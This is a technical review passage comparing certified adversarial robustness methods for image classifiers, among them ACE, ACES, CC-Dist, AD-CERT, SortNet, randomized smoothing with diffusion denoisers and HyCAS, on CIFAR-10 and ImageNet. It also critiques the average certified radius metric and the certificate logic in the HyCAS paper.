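ACE, the 2021 composite with a certified selector, has 8.5 points higher clean accuracy than CC-Dist but 36.9 points lower certified accuracy. Because neither is better on both measures, it is more useful to compare ACE with a coin flip between a certification network and a core network. Here the certification network is CC-Dist, and the core is the CIFAR-10 network with 98.5% clean accuracy that Bai and colleagues used for mixing. Using CC-Dist 49.7% of the time and the core otherwise matches ACE's clean accuracy of 90.1% and gives 32.0% certified accuracy, 4.5 points more than ACE.

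ACE's published pair is therefore no longer a reason to build a composite with a learned selector. This is not evidence against the selector itself, which had to work with the networks of 2021. Rebuilding ACE around a current certified network would be a much better test, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

The differences among the single networks are so small that tuning can reverse them. On TinyImageNet, Mao and colleagues report 30.6% clean and 21.0% certified accuracy for SABR, while De Palma reports 41.1% and 26.5% for the same method. De Palma notes that authors in this field, himself included, tune their methods on the test images, so all these figures are probably a little optimistic.

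Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist with the same teacher, verifier and settings as AD-CERT. At perturbation size 2/255 on CIFAR-10, CC-Dist had 59.8% certified accuracy and AD-CERT had 65.2%. De Palma's own runs of CC-Dist averaged 64.4%, so the shared settings probably suited AD-CERT better, and Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning could narrow the gap. Under attack, the retrained CC-Dist network had 70.0% accuracy and AD-CERT had 68.4%. The true robust accuracy is therefore between 59.8% and 70.0% for CC-Dist and between 65.2% and 68.4% for AD-CERT, so either network could be more robust.

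A teacher helps, but provable robustness still lowers clean accuracy. In De Palma's first run at perturbation size 2/255, the teacher had 88.2% clean accuracy and the student 81.6%. At 8/255, the figures were 78.2% and 55.1%. A composite could improve clean accuracy more at the larger size because the certified network is much less accurate there.

### Networks with a Lipschitz constraint

SortNet gets its certificates from its architecture instead of interval bounds. Its layers have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in the l-infinity norm, so changing each pixel value by at most ε changes each class score by at most ε. The gap between two class scores can therefore shrink by at most 2ε. At ε = 8/255, a prediction is certified if its score exceeds every other class score by more than 0.063, and checking this takes one pass through the network.

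At perturbation size 8/255 on CIFAR-10, SortNet beats AD-CERT by 1.1 points of clean accuracy and 4.6 points of certified accuracy. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this size. But SortNet is far behind at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, where its results are close to plain IBP's. SortNet's constraint probably restricts the network about as much at every size, whereas the blended losses can relax when the perturbations are small.

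SortNet would be an interesting certification network for ACE at 8/255, and a second SortNet could serve as the selector. Each proof would then take a single pass. SortNet's clean accuracy of 54.8% would matter less in a composite, because the core network would handle the images that the selector classifies as hard.

### Smoothing certificates converted to l-infinity

ACE and ACES use different norms, so no table compares them directly, but the conversion allows a comparison on CIFAR-10 at size 2/255. The smoothed systems below are certified at l2 radius 0.5, more than the 0.43 required, so their certified accuracies are lower bounds.

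| System | Clean accuracy | Certified at l-infinity 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ACES, SmoothADV training, θ = 0.3 | 97.4% | at least 29.4% |
| ACES, noise training, θ = 0.4 | 90.4% | at least 35.8% |
| ACE | 90.1% | 27.5% |
| Diffusion denoiser and classifier | 88.1% | at least 63.0% |
| CC-Dist | 81.6% | 64.4% |

At about the same clean accuracy, ACES has 8 points higher certified accuracy than ACE. With SmoothADV training, ACES has about the same certified accuracy as ACE and 7 points higher clean accuracy. ACES was tested on 500 images, which gives a sampling margin of about ±4 points, so the 8-point advantage at 90% clean accuracy is probably real.

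The denoiser system of Carlini and colleagues nearly matches CC-Dist on certified accuracy and is 6.5 points ahead on clean accuracy, even though De Palma designed CC-Dist for l-infinity perturbations and the denoiser system has to cover a much larger l2 ball. This is not a fair test of the two methods, because the denoiser system uses far larger networks and a classifier pretrained on many more photographs, it takes minutes to certify an image, and each certificate has a small chance of being false. For someone who can accept those conditions, it is the better system at this perturbation size.

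The result reverses at 8/255, where AD-CERT certifies 35.8% of images and SortNet 40.4%. Smoothing needs an l2 radius of 1.74 to cover a change of this size, and the best single smoothed network in the CIFAR-10 results of Sun and colleagues certifies 23.1% at radius 1.75. The conversion from l2 to l-infinity is even less favourable to smoothing on ImageNet, because a 224 by 224 image has 150,528 values. An l2 radius of 1.0 then covers an l-infinity change of only about two thirds of one brightness step.

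### Why average certified radius favours easy images

Horváth and colleagues summarise ACES by its average certified radius (ACR). This single number is convenient for drawing trade-off curves, but it rises mainly with progress on easy images, as Sun and colleagues showed with a constant classifier.

When the correct class has barely half of the noisy votes, one more percentage point raises the radius by about 0.025σ. Near the sampling cap of 3.8σ, the radius grows more than a thousand times as fast per unit of vote share. An image on which the correct class has less than half of the votes adds nothing to the ACR, so a training method can ignore it without lowering the ACR.

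Sun and colleagues tested whether ignoring hard images is enough to get a high ACR. They started with ordinary training on noisy images but, after a warm-up period, discarded the images that were still hard for the network. They also trained on the easiest images more often and searched for noise that would fool the network on those images. Their method had the highest ACR of those compared on CIFAR-10 at each of three noise levels. The table gives the results at σ = 0.5.

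| Training | ACR | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images, with noise | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| Emphasis on easy images | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

ACR is useful in that it reflects the real improvement at large radii, but it doesn't show that the network loses more than 9 points of accuracy at radius 0. The problem affects much of the literature. Sun and colleagues examined ten papers that customised a network and claimed the best results to date, and found that seven based the claim on ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

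For composites, the bias depends on the comparison. Within one noise level, ACR and certified accuracy lead to the same conclusion about ACES. At σ = 0.5, lowering θ from 1.0 to 0.3 reduces both ACR and certified accuracy at radius 1.0 by 7% of their values. Comparisons across noise levels are less reliable, and the headline gain of 15.8 points of clean accuracy at equal ACR comes from such a comparison.

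Sun and colleagues recommend choosing a radius and reporting the best certified accuracy that any noise level achieves at that radius. This works well for single networks, but comparisons of composites also need to include clean accuracy, because certified accuracy is always highest when the certification network is used alone.

### ACES beside newer smoothed networks

The ImageNet results below follow that advice and give certified accuracy at two l2 radii. All the systems use σ = 0.5 except dual smoothing, which picks a noise level for each image. The denoiser systems are those from earlier sections.

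| System | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One smoothed network, noise training | 57.2% | 45.8% | 37.2% |
| One smoothed network, consistency training | 55.0% | 50.2% | 44.0% |
| ACES, θ = 0.1 | 80.0% | 32.6% | 28.2% |
| ACES, θ = 0.3 | 68.8% | 44.4% | 39.2% |
| Diffusion denoiser (2022) | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% |
| Dual smoothing, fine-tuned (2025) | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% |
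| Denoiser, classifier fine-tuned on hard noise (2025) | 79% | – | 64% |

Horváth and colleagues used consistency training for their certification network. Compared with a single consistency-trained network, ACES at θ = 0.3 has nearly 14 points more clean accuracy and about 5 points less certified accuracy at radius 1.0.

ACES looks much weaker against the denoiser systems. At θ = 0.3, the 2022 denoiser beats it on all three figures. At θ = 0.1, ACES is 2.9 points ahead on clean accuracy but certifies only about half as many images at radius 1.0. The denoiser can use less noise for certificates at radius 0.5. At σ = 0.25, it has 82.8% clean accuracy and 71.1% certified accuracy, compared with 80.4% and 41.4% for the ACES model at the same σ.

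Most of this difference comes from the components. The denoiser system's classifier has 88.6% accuracy without noise, compared with 83.4% for the ACES core network, and it loses far less accuracy when smoothed than the ResNet50 in ACES does. Choosing at random between that classifier without noise and the full denoiser system at σ = 0.5 would give 80.0% clean accuracy and 40.6% certified accuracy at radius 1.0. At the same clean accuracy and radius, ACES has 28.2% certified accuracy, even with a good selector.

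The obvious next step is to use a denoiser system as the certification network inside ACES. The certificate would still be valid, because the smoothing theorem applies to any base classifier and the entropy selector uses only the class probabilities on each noisy copy. The composite would still have the 40.6% if the selector did no better than chance, and it could reach at most the denoiser system's own 54.3%.

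Newer results could raise that limit, though the evidence for them varies. The 64% for the fine-tuned denoiser was measured on 100 images, so its margin of error is about ±9 points. Deng and colleagues added small modules called adapters to a pretrained classifier and reached 65.1% certified accuracy at radius 1.0.

### HyCAS, a hybrid of deterministic and random layers

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) combines a Lipschitz constraint and randomness in one network, HyCAS. Each convolutional layer becomes three parallel streams. The first removes high spatial frequencies and then applies a convolution that cannot amplify changes in its input, the second applies only such a convolution, and the third uses random filters. The layer multiplies each stream's output by a random mask with values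 between 0 and 1, adds the result to the original output, and takes a weighted average of the three streams.

HyCAS can certify an image by ordinary randomized smoothing or by averaging the class scores over its internal randomness. The second method relies on a Lipschitz constant of 2, so each score changes by at most 2 per unit of l2 distance. The top class's lead over the runner-up therefore shrinks by at most 4 per unit, and the certified radius is a quarter of that lead.

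Dhar and colleagues report 69.2% clean accuracy on ImageNet at σ = 0.5, with 53.9% certified at radius 0.5 and 41.1% at radius 1.0. On CIFAR-10 they report 80.7%, 54.8% and 36.8%. Their certified accuracy on ImageNet is lower than that of the 2022 denoiser at both radii. There are also several reasons to doubt the certificates.

The published algorithm returns the certificate with the larger radius, but the two certificates belong to different classifiers. Suppose that at x the smoothed classifier certifies "cat" up to 0.5 and the averaged network certifies "dog" up to 0.3. The algorithm returns "cat" with radius 0.5. At a point 0.2 away, the radii may be 0.3 for "cat" and 0.5 for "dog". The algorithm then returns "dog", which makes the first certificate false. Mangal and colleagues found this error in cascades. Elsewhere, Dhar and colleagues describe reporting both radii separately, which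 avoids it.

The claim that stacked blocks still have a Lipschitz constant of 2 is also a problem. It does not hold if each block can double a change, because a stack of ten blocks can then multiply the change by 1,024. The algorithm compensates by scaling down the last layer. This can restore a valid bound if the estimate for the whole stack is sound, but it shrinks the leads and the certified radii by the same factor.

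The comparison with other methods is also unreliable. Dhar and colleagues credit Adaptive Randomized Smoothing at σ = 0.25 with certificates of radius 1.5 on 16.2% of CIFAR-10 images. With their 100,000 noisy copies, the radius formula for that method stops at 0.95. A radius of 1.5 would require about seven billion copies, all with the same vote. For ordinary smoothing on ImageNet, the figures seem to be in the wrong columns:

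| Ordinary smoothing, σ = 0.5 | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhar and colleagues | 57.3% | 45.9% | 36.8% | 28.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Sun and colleagues | 57.2% | – | 45.8% | – | 37.2% | 28.6% |

The two rows contain almost the same numbers, but Dhar and colleagues list each one at half the radius. Correcting the radii reduces HyCAS's lead over ordinary smoothing at radius 0.5 from 17 points to 8.

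The same experiments include two l2 Lipschitz networks, LOT (2022) and SLL (2023). On CIFAR-10, Dhar and colleagues report about 81% clean accuracy and 49% to 50% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 for both. They list separate results for two noise levels, although Lipschitz certificates don't require noise. These figures are therefore weak evidence about how Lipschitz networks compare with composites.

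### Which system leads where

At the highest clean accuracies on CIFAR-10, ACES has the best combination of results, with 97.4% clean accuracy and 29.4% certified accuracy at l2 radius 0.5. Its selector matters most in this range. Choosing at random between the ACES core network and the much stronger denoiser system would certify only about 9% of images at the same clean accuracy. At 90.4% clean accuracy, the random choice would certify about 50% and ACES only 35.8%, so the better certification network matters more than the selector there.

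On ImageNet, the denoiser systems lead at clean accuracies up to about 83%, and the composites published so far do not go meaningfully higher.

A single certified system always certifies at least as many inputs as a composite built around it. For l-infinity perturbations, the single systems that certify the most are AD-CERT and CC-Dist at small sizes and SortNet at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. If a probabilistic certificate is acceptable, the denoiser system is also among the best at 2/255. For l2 perturbations on ImageNet, the denoiser systems and adapters certify the most.

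Composites that average two networks are harder to compare with interval bounds or smoothing alone. Their certified results on CIFAR-10 come from a comparison with a less noisy smoothed network, and the mix did worse than that network under the better of its two published formulas. CC-Dist or AD-CERT could supply the robust half of such a mix for l-infinity perturbations. But the margin lemma requires a large enough proven lead in class probability, while the published certified accuracies count every image with a lead above zero. Someone would have to rerun the verifier with the stricter requirement to find out how many images would still be certified.
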